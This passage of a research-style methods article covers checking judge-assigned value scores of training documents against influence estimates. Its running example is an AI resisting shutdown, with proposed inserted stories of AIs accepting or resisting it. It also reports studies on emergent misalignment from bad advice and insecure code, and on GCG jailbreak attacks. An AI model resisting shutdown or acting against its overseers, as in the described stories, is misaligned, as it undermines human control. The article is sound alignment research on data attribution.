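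The measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and, here, below 0.01 for a random one. These results are for Llama-3.2-1B, except those for WildGuard, a separate classifier that doesn't depend on the model.

| Method | Without safe look-alikes | With safe look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| LESS (a version of TracIn for fine-tuning) | 0.70 | 0.48 |
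| Gradient similarity, normalised | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Similarity of internal activations | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| WildGuard | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The attribution methods often misidentified refusals as unsafe examples because the two shared a topic and style. Training on a refusal should make an unsafe answer less likely, so a correct estimator would have ranked the refusal near the bottom. But the queries were plain examples of unsafe behaviour. Pairs contrasting a refusal with an unsafe answer to the same prompt might have worked better, but the benchmark didn't include them.

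WildGuard can't replace attribution because, like Vector Filter, it classifies text without measuring how training on that text affects a model. Despite their errors, the attribution scores had some practical use, since the model became safer when Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest and retrained it.

The benchmark also tests factual tracing without shared names. The researchers changed names in the supporting texts, for instance from Microsoft to Google, so that word search (BM25) would no longer find them easily. With Llama-3.2-1B, BM25 placed 24% of the relevant examples in its top 50, compared with 49% for EK-FAC and 58% for normalised gradient similarity. No method was best on every task, so a good result on facts is only weak evidence that an estimator will work on values.

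### A known-answer test for values

Sindlinger and colleagues chose traits a filter can isolate and a model plausibly learns from specific examples. Values probably meet neither condition. A search for "himself" finds nearly every sentence with that pronoun, but no search will find every text in which someone accepts being overruled. A model may also learn an attitude from thousands of weak hints. If removing facts is difficult, removing all the text that encourages accepting shutdown is probably impossible.

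Inserting documents is therefore more practical than removing them. Tice and colleagues have already shown that synthetic documents about AI can change what a base model chooses. For a test about shutdown, a developer could insert several groups of equal size:

| Inserted documents | Mistake they would reveal |
|---|---|
| Stories in which an AI accepts shutdown | The estimator misses direct evidence |
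| The same stories with the AI resisting | It recognises the topic but not the direction |
| Stories of people who accept being relieved of command, with no mention of AI or shutdown | It depends on shared words |
| Help pages on switching off a laptop | It responds to vocabulary alone |
| Stories by the same language model on unrelated subjects | It responds to the style of synthetic text |

The developer has to measure the effect of each group of documents by training without the groups, one at a time. The developer should not assume a group's effect from its content, since Tice and colleagues' stories of misaligned AIs improved the finished assistant.

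That means six corpora, one complete and five with a group missing, and 18 models if the developer does three runs of each. If each model takes as long to train as the 1-billion-parameter model in *LinMix*, the total is about 4,200 GPU-hours. Smaller models would need much less. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 GPU-hours for their whole project, including failed runs. But a small model may not have the disposition, and a pass at one size doesn't guarantee a pass at another.

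Inserted documents also have a higher proportion of relevant content than ordinary web pages, so an estimator may find a thousand stories written to teach one attitude but miss a forum comment that hints at it. The developer can look for this limit by repeating the test with fewer inserted documents, or with the relevant scene placed in longer texts, until the estimator no longer finds the inserted documents.

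### Agreement between methods

A less demanding check is to run two attribution methods and see whether they agree. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) did this in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* with 12 methods based on gradients, internal activations, text embeddings or shared words. They fine-tuned seven base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five datasets and compared how the methods ranked 1,000 random documents.

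Across models and datasets, methods of different kinds agreed poorly. Gradient-based and embedding-based rankings had a correlation close to zero. Even plain gradient similarity and its Hessian-corrected version had almost no correlation on average over the full ranking.

The researchers also took random pairs of documents and tested whether one method's scores predicted which document the other method would rank higher. When both methods were from the gradient family, accuracy was usually above 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of documents without agreeing on the full ranking.

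There is reason to doubt this interpretation. If two rankings put a share c of all pairs in the same order, Kendall's rank correlation is

τ = 2c − 1

The prediction model could learn to reverse a method's order when that worked better, so its accuracy for a query is roughly

(1 + |τ|) / 2

An average accuracy of 75% thus corresponds to correlations with an average absolute value of about 0.5. Their signed average can be close to zero only if they are positive for some queries and negative for others. Two methods that give opposite orders for half the queries would look interchangeable on this measure, even though they would disagree about which stories encourage shutdown resistance. Comparisons of methods for value scores should therefore report the signed correlation for each query.

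Small changes in implementation can also matter. In a check with 16 query pairs per phenomenon, Sindlinger and colleagues applied the same curvature correction in different ways and found correlations as low as 0.20 between the resulting scores, although precision at 10 differed by at most 6 points. Two estimators can evidently rank similarly good documents at the top while scoring much of the rest differently.

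Two gradient methods can agree closely and both be wrong, for example if both confuse refusals with unsafe answers. If they disagree, at least one of them is unreliable, but finding out which requires a known-answer test.

### Variation between training runs

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi found that influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow image networks but often wrong for deep and wide ones. Li, Zhao and colleagues reported poor results in most settings in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). They blamed errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning, and the fact that changes in parameters don't necessarily produce matching changes in behaviour. The later results on grammar and facts are better than these papers would suggest, but the estimator still needs testing.

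Part of the early trouble may have come from the retraining that estimates were checked against. Two runs on the same corpus give different models if the initial parameters or the order of the data differ. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. They describe leave-one-out retraining as "not broken, just noisy", because removing a single document shifts this distribution so slightly that one retrained model gives almost no information about the document's effect.

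A short calculation shows how noisy it can be. Let σ be the standard deviation of a disposition across runs on the same corpus, and δ the effect of removing some documents. With R runs of each corpus, the standard error of the difference is

SE = σ √(2/R)

For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% level, the developer needs about

R = 16 σ² / δ²

Suppose the rate of shutdown resistance varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If a group of documents changes the rate by 6 points, measuring that effect takes about four runs of each corpus, or slightly more because the developer must also estimate the standard deviation. Measuring the effect of a single story that changes the rate by 0.001 points would take 144 million runs of each. A known-answer test should therefore establish the effects of groups, even though the estimator scores single documents.

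Averages can also hide important differences between training runs. In a small regression problem studied by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, removing one data point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another barely changed the average but made predictions vary far more between runs. Similarly, a document could make models that strongly resist shutdown more common without changing the average rate of resistance. The researchers propose comparing the variance or the whole distribution as well as the mean.

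*F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a statistical test. It defines a document's influence as how easily one could tell runs with the document from runs without it. The score, μ, is the distance between two normal distributions, measured in standard deviations. With μ = 1, someone who saw a single result could correctly guess which distribution it came from 69% of the time. To avoid hundreds of training runs, the method collects gradient similarities at many checkpoints of one run, both with and without the document, and compares the two sets.

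The researchers tested f-INE by planting negative sentiment in a small instruction dataset. They added 50 instructions with biased answers about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the result. Negative responses rose by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion. The researchers then ranked the training examples by influence, using three training runs. The top fifth of the f-INE ranking contained more than 60% of the biased Biden examples, compared with 44% for LESS and 20% expected by chance.

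Over the whole dataset, f-INE scores also varied less between runs than LESS scores. Their coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the size of the mean) was 64% lower on average.

This is a useful known-answer test, but an easy one. The biased examples share a subject with the test questions, and the comparison included neither a word search nor neutral examples about Biden. The result therefore doesn't show that f-INE detects sentiment rather than subject. Lower variation across runs doesn't prove accuracy either, since BM25 gives the same scores after every run because it ignores the model.

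Developers should compute influence for several runs, as Paulo and colleagues did for bad advice, and report at least:

- how many runs they used and whether the initial parameters, the data order or both differed
- the rank correlation between runs, overall and within each band of value scores
- how often a document's influence has the same sign in every run
- how much the lists of most influential documents overlap

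A common measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of documents on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of 1,000 share 500 documents, the index is 500/1,500, or 0.33. For two random lists of the same size drawn from 200,000 documents, it would be about 0.0025, so even a low index can be far above chance.

The developer should also repeat the final comparison with value scores for each run and use the spread between runs as the error bar. Scoring more documents from one run makes the result more precise for that model, but doesn't show whether it holds for another model trained on the same corpus. If there is only one run of a large model, several smaller models can at least indicate how much rankings vary between runs.

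### A minimum standard

There is no agreed pass mark for attribution methods. The following would be a reasonable minimum before using one to judge value scores, with the exact thresholds fixed in advance:

1. Removing the inserted documents changes the disposition by clearly more than the variation between runs.
2. The estimator finds the inserted documents well above chance in a pool as large as the one planned for the real comparison. It also beats BM25 on documents that share few words with the query.
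3. Among documents on the same topic, it ranks those that strengthen the disposition above those that weaken it. A success rate of 70% of pairs would be a modest target, and the result should be clearly better than 50% in every run.
4. It does much better on the trained model than on the same architecture with random parameters.
5. The conclusions hold in at least three training runs and for several damping values.

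An estimator that fails the third requirement could still find documents about AI, but it should not be used to decide whether a judge has scored them correctly.

Even a good estimator will make a value score look worse than it is. If its errors are unrelated to the scores, then

observed correlation = true correlation × accuracy of the estimator

Here the true correlation is between value scores and actual effects, and the estimator's accuracy is the correlation between estimated and actual effects. Researchers can approximate this accuracy with the linear datamodeling score. They retrain the model on many random subsets of the data, use the influence estimates to predict each result, and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results. The score measures accuracy for groups of documents, so it is only a rough guide to accuracy for single documents.

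If the true correlation is 0.5 and the estimator's accuracy is 0.4, the developer will observe a correlation of only 0.2 and might discard a useful score. Errors that the judge and the estimator share, such as reacting to the word "shutdown" regardless of what the story says about it, would instead raise the observed correlation.

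## Comparing influence with document scores

Once an estimator has passed these tests, a developer can use it to check value scores. The order of the work matters, because anyone who looks at the influential documents first can usually find some reason why their scores make sense. A sensible order is:

1. Write down which documents should strengthen the disposition, and in which model.
2. Rank the documents by influence.
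3. Compare the ranking with the scores.
4. Check whether topic, genre, style or shared words could produce the same agreement.

### The expected direction

For the rubric from the mining-station example, the prediction might be that documents with low totals make the base model more likely to resist shutdown and documents with high totals make it less likely to. The finished assistant needs a separate prediction because post-training can reverse a document's effect, as it did for some of the documents Tice and colleagues added.

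High-scoring and low-scoring documents also need separate tests. In the base models from the same experiment, documents about aligned AIs had a much larger effect than documents about misaligned ones. A score could therefore predict influence well for good examples but hardly at all for bad ones.

The developer should also decide in advance on the statistic, the cut-off and the result that would count as failure. Reading the top documents is still useful for finding explanations, but Matlin and colleagues want any such explanation to predict results that weren't used to form it. The developer could split the sample at random, explore one half and leave the other unexamined until the prediction is final. All pages from one website should go into the same half, since they often share text.

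### Enrichment and topic

In an invented example, a developer draws a simple random sample of 1 million documents and ranks them by their influence on resisting shutdown. The judge finds that 20,000 of them are about AI and scores 10,000 of those as hostile depictions, meaning that the AI in them works against people. The 1,000 most influential documents include 100 about AI, and 60 of these are hostile.

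For hostile depictions, this gives

precision at 1,000 = 60 / 1,000 = 6%

Enrichment compares this with how common the property is in the comparison set:

enrichment = 6% / 1% = 6

Hostile depictions are thus six times as common among the most influential documents as in the sample. This evidence for the score looks weaker when one compares hostile depictions only with other documents about AI.

| Property | Share of sample | Share of top 1,000 | Enrichment |
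|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, among all documents | 10,000 of 1,000,000 (1%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) | 6 |
| About AI, among all documents | 20,000 of 1,000,000 (2%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 5 |
| Hostile, among documents about AI | 10,000 of 20,000 (50%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 1.2 |

The first figure is the product of the other two, 5 × 1.2. Most of the enrichment occurs because documents about AI are influential whatever attitude they express, so a keyword filter for AI would have found nearly the same pattern.

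Even the enrichment of 1.2 is uncertain. If half of all AI documents are hostile, a random draw of 100 would contain 50 hostile ones on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The 95% interval for the observed share runs from about 50% to 70%, or an enrichment of 1.0 to 1.4.

How bad this is depends on what the score is used for. A developer who uses it to filter out hostile depictions would still remove documents that are more influential than average. But the rubric is supposed to distinguish stories that encourage resistance from stories that discourage it, and the evidence that it does so is weak.

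The 1,000 documents at the other end of the ranking, with the most negative influence, provide a check. These documents most discourage resistance, so hostile depictions should be rare among the AI documents there. If 58 of 100 were hostile at that end too, the score would not distinguish documents that encourage resistance from those that discourage it. The ranking therefore has to keep the sign of each influence.

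If the sample is stratified, the developer has to weight the counts and replace the top 1,000 with the documents that represent the most influential 0.1% of the corpus.

### What each statistic misses

Two other statistics use the whole ranking. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each score and each influence with its rank, gives tied documents the average of their ranks, and calculates the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Documents that don't mention AI have no value score, so the developer should leave them out.

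AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen hostile document has a higher influence than a randomly chosen non-hostile one. It is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for perfect separation.

| Statistic | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at k | Share of the top k with the property | How common the property is elsewhere, and everything below rank k |
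| Enrichment | That share relative to the comparison set | Everything below rank k |
| Rank correlation | Whether the two orders agree over the whole range | Disagreement at the very top, and effects that are strong at both ends of the scale |
| AUC | How well influence separates two groups | Where in the ranking the separation occurs |

Enrichment also has a ceiling that depends on how common the property is. Since 1% of the sample is hostile, the first enrichment in the example could have been as high as 100, but among documents about AI, where about half are hostile, it could not have exceeded 2. Odds ratios have no such ceiling. The odds of being hostile are 60 to 40 for documents about AI in the top 1,000 and almost even for the rest, so the odds ratio is 1.5.

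The choice of k is partly arbitrary, so reporting the ratio for several values is better. Drug researchers use the same ratio when they rank molecules by predicted activity, and *GNN-MA*, a study in that field, reports it for the top 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%.

Two rankings can be highly correlated and still have noticeably different top documents. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) ranked 200 training examples by influence on two sets of evaluation prompts, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.86. Their top-50 lists shared 40 examples, for a Jaccard index of 0.667.

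Rank correlation can also miss a real effect. OpenAI has suggested that any text on this topic makes alignment more salient. If so, documents at both ends of the scale could push a model in the same direction, and the correlation would be close to zero even though the documents had strong effects. A plot of average influence for each score would show this pattern.

Attribution methods with the same AUC can also differ greatly in how many hostile documents they rank near the top. Suppose one method puts 1,000 hostile documents at the top of the 20,000 about AI and orders the rest at random. Another puts 1,000 non-hostile documents at the bottom and orders the rest at random. Both have an AUC of 0.55, but hostile documents make up 100% of the first method's top 1,000 and 53% of the second's.

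Drug researchers disagree about how much weight to give the top of a ranking. *Implicit-descriptor ligand-based virtual screening by means of collaborative filtering* criticises AUC for ignoring whether the hits come at the very top, where a laboratory would start testing. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* defends AUC as the steadier measure because it uses all the data and, when averaged over many targets, predicts performance at the top well. A developer who studies only one disposition can't average this way, and so should report both AUC and enrichment.

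None of the four statistics uses the size of the influence. The top document could be a hundred times as influential as the one at rank 1,000, so the developer should also report the average influence for each band of scores.

### Genre and style

Comparing only documents about AI removes one rival explanation, but others remain. Suppose that 4,000 of the 20,000 documents about AI are fiction and that the judge scored three quarters of the fiction as hostile. The top 1,000 might then look like this:

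| Documents about AI | In sample | Hostile in sample | In top 1,000 | Hostile in top 1,000 | Expected from genre alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 4,000 | 3,000 (75%) | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| Other | 16,000 | 7,000 (44%) | 40 | 15 | 17.5 |
| Total | 20,000 | 10,000 (50%) | 100 | 60 | 62.5 |

Fiction is both influential here and often hostile, which is enough to explain the enrichment of 1.2. Within each genre, hostile documents are no more common in the top 1,000 than expected.

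A Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test combines such comparisons across groups. For each group i, let aᵢ and bᵢ be the numbers of hostile and other documents in the top 1,000, cᵢ and dᵢ the same numbers for the rest of the sample, and nᵢ the group's total. The combined odds ratio is

OR = Σᵢ (aᵢdᵢ / nᵢ) / Σᵢ (bᵢcᵢ / nᵢ)

In the example, this gives 0.89, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.4, down from 1.5 without the split by genre. Vetter and colleagues used the same test to compare models fine-tuned on synthetic pairs derived from their retrieved documents with models fine-tuned on pairs derived from random ones. Within each combination of model and learning rate, the retrieved documents led to more misaligned answers, with a combined odds ratio of 2.32.

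Style can affect the judge as well as the model. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) examined a classifier that rates web pages for educational quality. Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia raised their scores in all 26 subject areas. The researchers also asked people to rate 100 pages using the same instructions as the classifier's language-model judge, and the human ratings averaged 0.77 points lower. The scores of these pages had changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

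A value judge could have similar preferences, such as for calm and formal prose. To test for this, the developer can rewrite a few hundred documents in another style, keeping the events and attitudes unchanged, and score them again. If the scores change but the estimated influence doesn't, or vice versa, style is affecting one of the two measurements.

The best control is a matched set in which only the relevant property varies. *Follow the Gradient* used such a set to study fine-tuning on insecure code, which can make a model harmful in conversations unrelated to programming. The study took 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones, and measured how similar each example's gradient was to the gradients of the misaligned model's harmful answers. Insecure examples tended to have higher similarity than secure ones, with an AUC of 0.604 for a Qwen model and 0.865 for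 a Mistral model.

Both groups consist of code, so programming as a topic can't explain these results. The Qwen figure is still low, although it comes from a setting where the researchers knew that the insecure code had caused the behaviour. Even a sound value score for web documents might do no better within a topic.

### Word overlap

Vocabulary is harder to control for than genre. Texts about hostile machines use words such as "shutdown" and "override", which the query is also likely to contain. BM25 scores documents by the words they share with the query, so it can be used to estimate how much of the agreement between influence and document scores those words could explain.

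Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, compared BM25 with influence for six models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. They wrote 100 opening phrases with the help of a language model, such as "To open the locked door, you'll need", and let each model continue them. Each phrase with its continuation served as a query. They then ranked 100,000 random web documents, cut to 300 tokens, by BM25 and by the size of their EK-FAC influence. These are the results for OLMo 2 1B:

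| Comparison | Result | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in both top-100 lists | 11% | 0.1% |
| BM25's top 100 found in influence's top 1,000 | 34% | 1% |
| Influence's top 100 found in BM25's top 1,000 | 28% | 1% |
| AUC when influence separates BM25's top 100 from random documents | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| AUC when BM25 separates influence's top 100 from random documents | 0.63 | 0.5 |

Documents that share many words with a query therefore tend to have a large influence on it. A value score that depends partly on vocabulary would agree with influence to some extent even if the values in the text made no difference. The last row shows that word overlap leaves much of the influence unexplained, because BM25 does poorly at identifying many of the most influential documents. This is another reason not to use word search as a prefilter.

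A better estimator won't necessarily reduce the overlap. The overlap rose from 1% with plain gradient similarity to 11% with EK-FAC, probably because training on a text does make its words more likely.

The overlap ranged from almost complete to none across queries, so the developer has to measure it for the disposition in question. The queries were everyday sentences, and Anders and colleagues ignored the sign of the influence, so their results don't show whether shared words can predict if a document encourages or discourages a behaviour.

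Influence methods can rank documents highly just because they look like the query. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* tested this by fine-tuning a model on invented facts, so the researchers knew which documents the model had learned each fact from. When they added irrelevant documents in the format of the query, the share of correct documents that EK-FAC retrieved fell, and the share for TRAK dropped to almost zero. BM25 did well throughout because each fact contained unusual names. Attitudes have no such names, so BM25 would probably do worse on them.

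The simplest way to include BM25 is to use it to rank the sample for the same query and repeat every calculation. If BM25's top 1,000 also contained 60 hostile depictions, vocabulary shared with the query would be enough to explain the enrichment of 6.

A partial correlation estimates what remains after allowing for BM25. If r_si is the correlation between value score and influence, r_sb that between value score and BM25, and r_ib that between influence and BM25, it is

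r = (r_si − r_sb r_ib) / √((1 − r_sb²)(1 − r_ib²))

With correlations of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the adjusted correlation is 0.13, less than half the original 0.3. The adjustment can remove too much, because a text's words also convey its attitude. For example, a story in which a computer refuses an order has to contain words for refusing. The adjusted and unadjusted correlations are best read as a range.

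*GRASP* (2026), a study of attribution for pretraining data, recommends reporting uncertainty and negative controls, and warns against treating an attribution score as proof that one document caused a behaviour. One negative control for value scores is to shuffle them many times among documents of the same topic and genre, comparing each shuffled set with influence. The real scores should agree with influence more closely than nearly all the shuffled sets do. Another control is to have the judge score something irrelevant, such as whether a text approves of home cooking. If those scores agree with influence on shutdown resistance just as well as the value scores do, the value scores have not passed the check.

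### Correcting for noise

Noise in either measurement makes the correlation between them smaller. The standard correction, due to the psychologist Charles Spearman, is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the scores × reliability of the influences)

Reliability is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same documents. For the scores, the developer can run the judge twice. For influence, they can use two training runs. If the observed correlation is 0.3 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.7,

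0.3 / √(0.8 × 0.7) = 0.3 / 0.748 ≈ 0.40

A developer with only one training run could partly assess the reliability of influence scores by resampling. *Perceptual similarity judgments do not predict the distribution of errors*, a psychology paper about memory, estimated reliability by repeatedly resampling each participant's responses and correlating the results. Doing the same with the query prompts would measure the noise from the choice of prompts, but not the variation between training runs.

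The correction accounts only for random variation, not for errors an estimator repeats in every run. The 0.40 is therefore an estimate of how well noise-free scores would agree with noise-free influence estimates, not with the documents' actual effects. To estimate agreement with the actual effects, the developer needs the estimator's accuracy, as in the formula at the end of the previous section.

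The formula also assumes that the two sets of errors are unrelated. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that other kinds of error can raise or lower a correlation. If errors shared by the judge and the estimator have already inflated the observed 0.3, the correction will inflate it further.

Reliability should be measured on the same documents as the correlation. Any judge can tell a story about AI from a recipe, so reliability may be 0.95 over the whole sample but only 0.6 among documents about AI. The correction widens the margin of error. If the observed correlation is 0.3 ± 0.06, the corrected one is 0.40 ± 0.08, even before allowing for uncertainty in the reliabilities. When the reliabilities are very low, the corrected correlation can exceed 1, which is impossible for a real correlation. For example, reliabilities of 0.2 and 0.3 would turn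 an observed correlation of 0.3 into 1.22.

### Bad advice

The closest comparison is in Paulo and colleagues' study of bad advice. They checked both a safety classifier and a judge's rubric against influence, then retrained models to see which was right. The study covers fine-tuning on short question-and-answer pairs, not pretraining on web documents.

The experiments used three datasets of wrong or unsafe advice about cars, careers and education, with 5,900 training examples from each. Most used a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 already trained to follow instructions. The judge rated more than 95% of this model's answers to the 44 test questions as aligned before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on bad career advice, about 45% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they scored below 3 on the judge's scale from 0 to 9.

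The researchers estimated each example's influence with EK-FAC and with the cosine similarity of gradients. For comparison, they ranked the examples with the safety classifier WildGuard. It labelled every example unsafe, so they used the probabilities behind its labels, which its developers had not calibrated for this purpose. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, with 12 combinations of starting parameters and data order for each condition. These are the results for career advice:

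| Examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | Almost unchanged |
| 20% most influential by EK-FAC | About 40% |
| 20% least influential by EK-FAC | Almost 55% |
| 20% most harmful by WildGuard | No significant change |
| 20% least harmful by WildGuard | About 47% |

Removing the top of the influence ranking instead of the bottom made a difference of nearly 15 points. The difference was far smaller for WildGuard. An example's length and the model's loss on it had little or no predictive value. Gradient similarity did almost as well as EK-FAC.

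In the selection experiments, the researchers trained only on chosen examples. Training on 5% of the data gave a misalignment rate as high as 60% or as low as 20%, depending on which examples they chose. They also divided the examples into ten equal groups by influence and trained a model on each. The most influential group gave a rate about 20 points higher than a random tenth of the data did, and the least influential group gave a rate about 20 points lower. Between these extremes, the rate fell fairly steadily with influence, with some exceptions, so the ranking was informative across its whole range. WildGuard's ranking also showed a trend, but usually a weaker one.

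Part of the difference may come from how strongly the models learned to give bad advice at all. Models trained on the least influential fifth of the data gave bad advice within the original subject slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full dataset. Ranking by influence may therefore have selected examples that teach the narrow task well, along with any that make a model broadly harmful.

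The judge's rubric is the nearest thing in the study to a document value score. It covered five properties:

- how wrong the advice is
- how much harm it could do
- how vulnerable the user is
- how subtle the problem is
- how confident the answer sounds

Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, and the examples that Paulo and colleagues print fit this pattern. One of the most influential tells a customer service worker to explain a career break by claiming to have been an undercover intelligence agent. One of the least influential recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. Choosing training examples by the rubric changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence did. Despite the correlation with wrongness and overconfidence, the researchers say they found no convincing explanation for what makes an example influential.

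### Mixed good and bad advice

All the examples in those experiments were bad, which put WildGuard at a disadvantage. Paulo and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a dataset that was half good advice and half bad. WildGuard identified the bad advice almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC.

The paper's discussion is ambiguous about which ranking filtered the data better, but the detailed results are clearer. Training only on the safest fifth of the data according to WildGuard, or only on the least influential fifth according to EK-FAC, did not produce a misaligned model. Removing the worst fifth under each ranking and training on the rest led to slightly less misalignment with EK-FAC than with WildGuard, even though WildGuard removed more of the bad advice.

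The difference in removal is small, so the main result is that a content score worked about as well as influence when the data contained both good and bad advice, but was of little use when all the advice was bad. This resembles the invented web sample, where the score did well against all documents but poorly among documents about AI. The mixed dataset also shows that a score can have a high AUC for recognising content without being the better guide to the effects of training on it.

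### Agreement between runs and between models

Influence rankings from different training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. These figures can serve as the reliability of influence in the noise correction, at least for fine-tuning.

Different models agreed much less. For advice about cars, most correlations between models ranged from 0.3 to 0.6, and for careers and education some were negative. Noise explains only part of this disagreement. With a reliability of 0.8 for both models, correcting for noise raises correlations of 0.3 and 0.6 to about 0.38 and 0.75.

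Retraining gave similar results. Influence scores from another model usually still worked for filtering, but less well than the model's own. Scores from models in the same family had no clear advantage. In one case, scores from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 had only half as much effect on the 7-billion-parameter version as the smaller model's own scores.

A document's value score is the same for every model, which limits how well it can match the models' influence rankings on average. If the influence rankings of many models have an average correlation of c with each other, no single score can have an average correlation above about √c with them. For c = 0.45, the limit is 0.67. A developer who finds a correlation of 0.4 for one model should compare it with a limit like this, not with 1.

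It is unclear how much of this carries over to pretraining. The advice examples all had the same format and nearly the same purpose, so the models could differ only on fine distinctions. Web documents vary far more, which could increase agreement between models. But each document has a much smaller effect, and more training follows that could change it. Paulo and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, in a single pass, and measured the behaviour immediately afterwards.

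### Filtering a large instruction dataset

*Follow the Gradient* offers some evidence from more varied data. The researchers took Tulu 3, a set of 939,343 mostly harmless instruction examples, and removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe responses. For comparison, they had a language-model judge score each example's safety from 0 to 5 and removed the worst 20%. They fine-tuned three small models on each version and attacked them with GCG, which adds an optimised string of text to a harmful request. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

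| Model | All data | Judge's worst 20% removed | Most unsafe gradients removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The judge's scores made almost no difference, perhaps because few of the examples were openly harmful. The judge removed 15.4% to 15.6% of each of three mathematics collections, while the gradient ranking removed 7.9% to 19.4%.

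All the gradients came from a single model with 600 million parameters, yet filtering helped all three model families. This is better transfer than Paulo and colleagues found, perhaps because the examples differed more. However, the test measured resistance to attack, not a model's values. Safety scores from 0 to 5 are also a coarse measure for harmless text.

### Human preference labels

Researchers have also used influence to check judgements made by people. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, studied the labels used to train a reward model. A reward model learns from people's choices between two answers, then grades a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. They took 15,000 choices from an Anthropic dataset and flipped a small share to favour longer or more flattering answers. They then used influence to look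 for choices that made the reward model worse on a validation set without that bias.

Influence identified the flipped labels with an AUC of 0.8 for length and 0.711 for flattery, compared with about 0.6 for simpler statistical methods. The researchers also applied the length test to the original labels. People who reviewed the 100 most suspicious labels judged 47 of them wrong, 3.6 times as many as the 13 in a random sample of 100.

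This differs from checking a document value score, because the labels were part of the training data, not a prediction about it. But the result depended on the validation set, just as attribution for a disposition depends on the query. When Min and colleagues took the validation examples from a different dataset, the AUC fell to 0.62.

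## When influential documents have unexpected scores

To improve a rubric, a developer has to look at individual documents whose value scores don't match their influence and work out why. The correlation between scores and influence is little help in deciding what to change.

"High" and "low" scores can be confusing because a high score from a toxicity classifier predicts bad behaviour, while a high total on the mining-station rubric predicts good behaviour. It is simpler to say that the judge flags a document when its score predicts that training on it will strengthen the disposition. For shutdown resistance, that could mean flagging any document with a negative total.

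### The four combinations

Suppose the developer takes the 20,000 documents about AI from the invented sample, half of which are flagged as hostile. The developer then separates out the 10% with the most influence towards resisting shutdown.

| | 2,000 most influential | Other 18,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,300 (agreement) | 8,700 (possible false alarms) |
| Not flagged | 700 (possible misses) | 9,300 (agreement) |

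The 1,300 documents can't all be counted as successes, because the judge and the estimator may both have reacted to the same words. The 9,300 documents are weak evidence for the score, since most documents have little influence on any particular behaviour.

How much each kind of mismatch matters depends on how the scores are used. If the developer filters the corpus by score, a false alarm removes harmless text and a miss leaves a cause of the behaviour in place. The developer should also separate the documents among the 8,700 that have almost no influence from those with strongly negative influence. Flagging a story that makes the model less likely to resist shutdown is a worse error than flagging one with no effect, because filtering it out would make the model more likely to resist.

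It helps to draw perhaps 50 documents at random from each of the four groups, mix them, and have someone describe them without knowing which group each came from. If half of the misses contain role-play but so do half of the other documents, role-play doesn't explain the misses, and someone who read only the misses couldn't know that.

### Finding the cause

The same few causes can produce both kinds of mismatch, though they look different in each.

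| Possible cause | How it produces a miss | How it produces a false alarm | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong score | The judge overlooks irony or an indirect threat | The judge treats a quoted threat as the author's view | Have people apply the same rubric without seeing the influence |
| Wrong influence estimate | A page of repeated text ranks high | Scaling by length pushes a long story down the ranking | Repeat with another training run, damping value and method |
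| Few relevant tokens | One scene in a long page has nearly all the influence | The judge reacts to one scene, and other passages cancel its influence | Score and attribute each passage separately |
| Shared wording | The page shares words with the query but not its meaning | The judge reacts to words such as "override" | Reword the document and repeat both measurements |
| Redundancy | Rarely applies | Many other documents have the same effect | Estimate influence at an early checkpoint, or for the whole group |
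| An effect the rubric doesn't describe | The text has a property that no question covers | The text depicts the behaviour without making the model adopt it | Write documents with and without the property, and train on them |

A wrong score and a gap in the rubric are easy to confuse. If a careful person applying the same rubric would give a different score, the judge made a mistake, and a better prompt or a stronger judge may fix it. If they would give the same score, the rubric needs changing.

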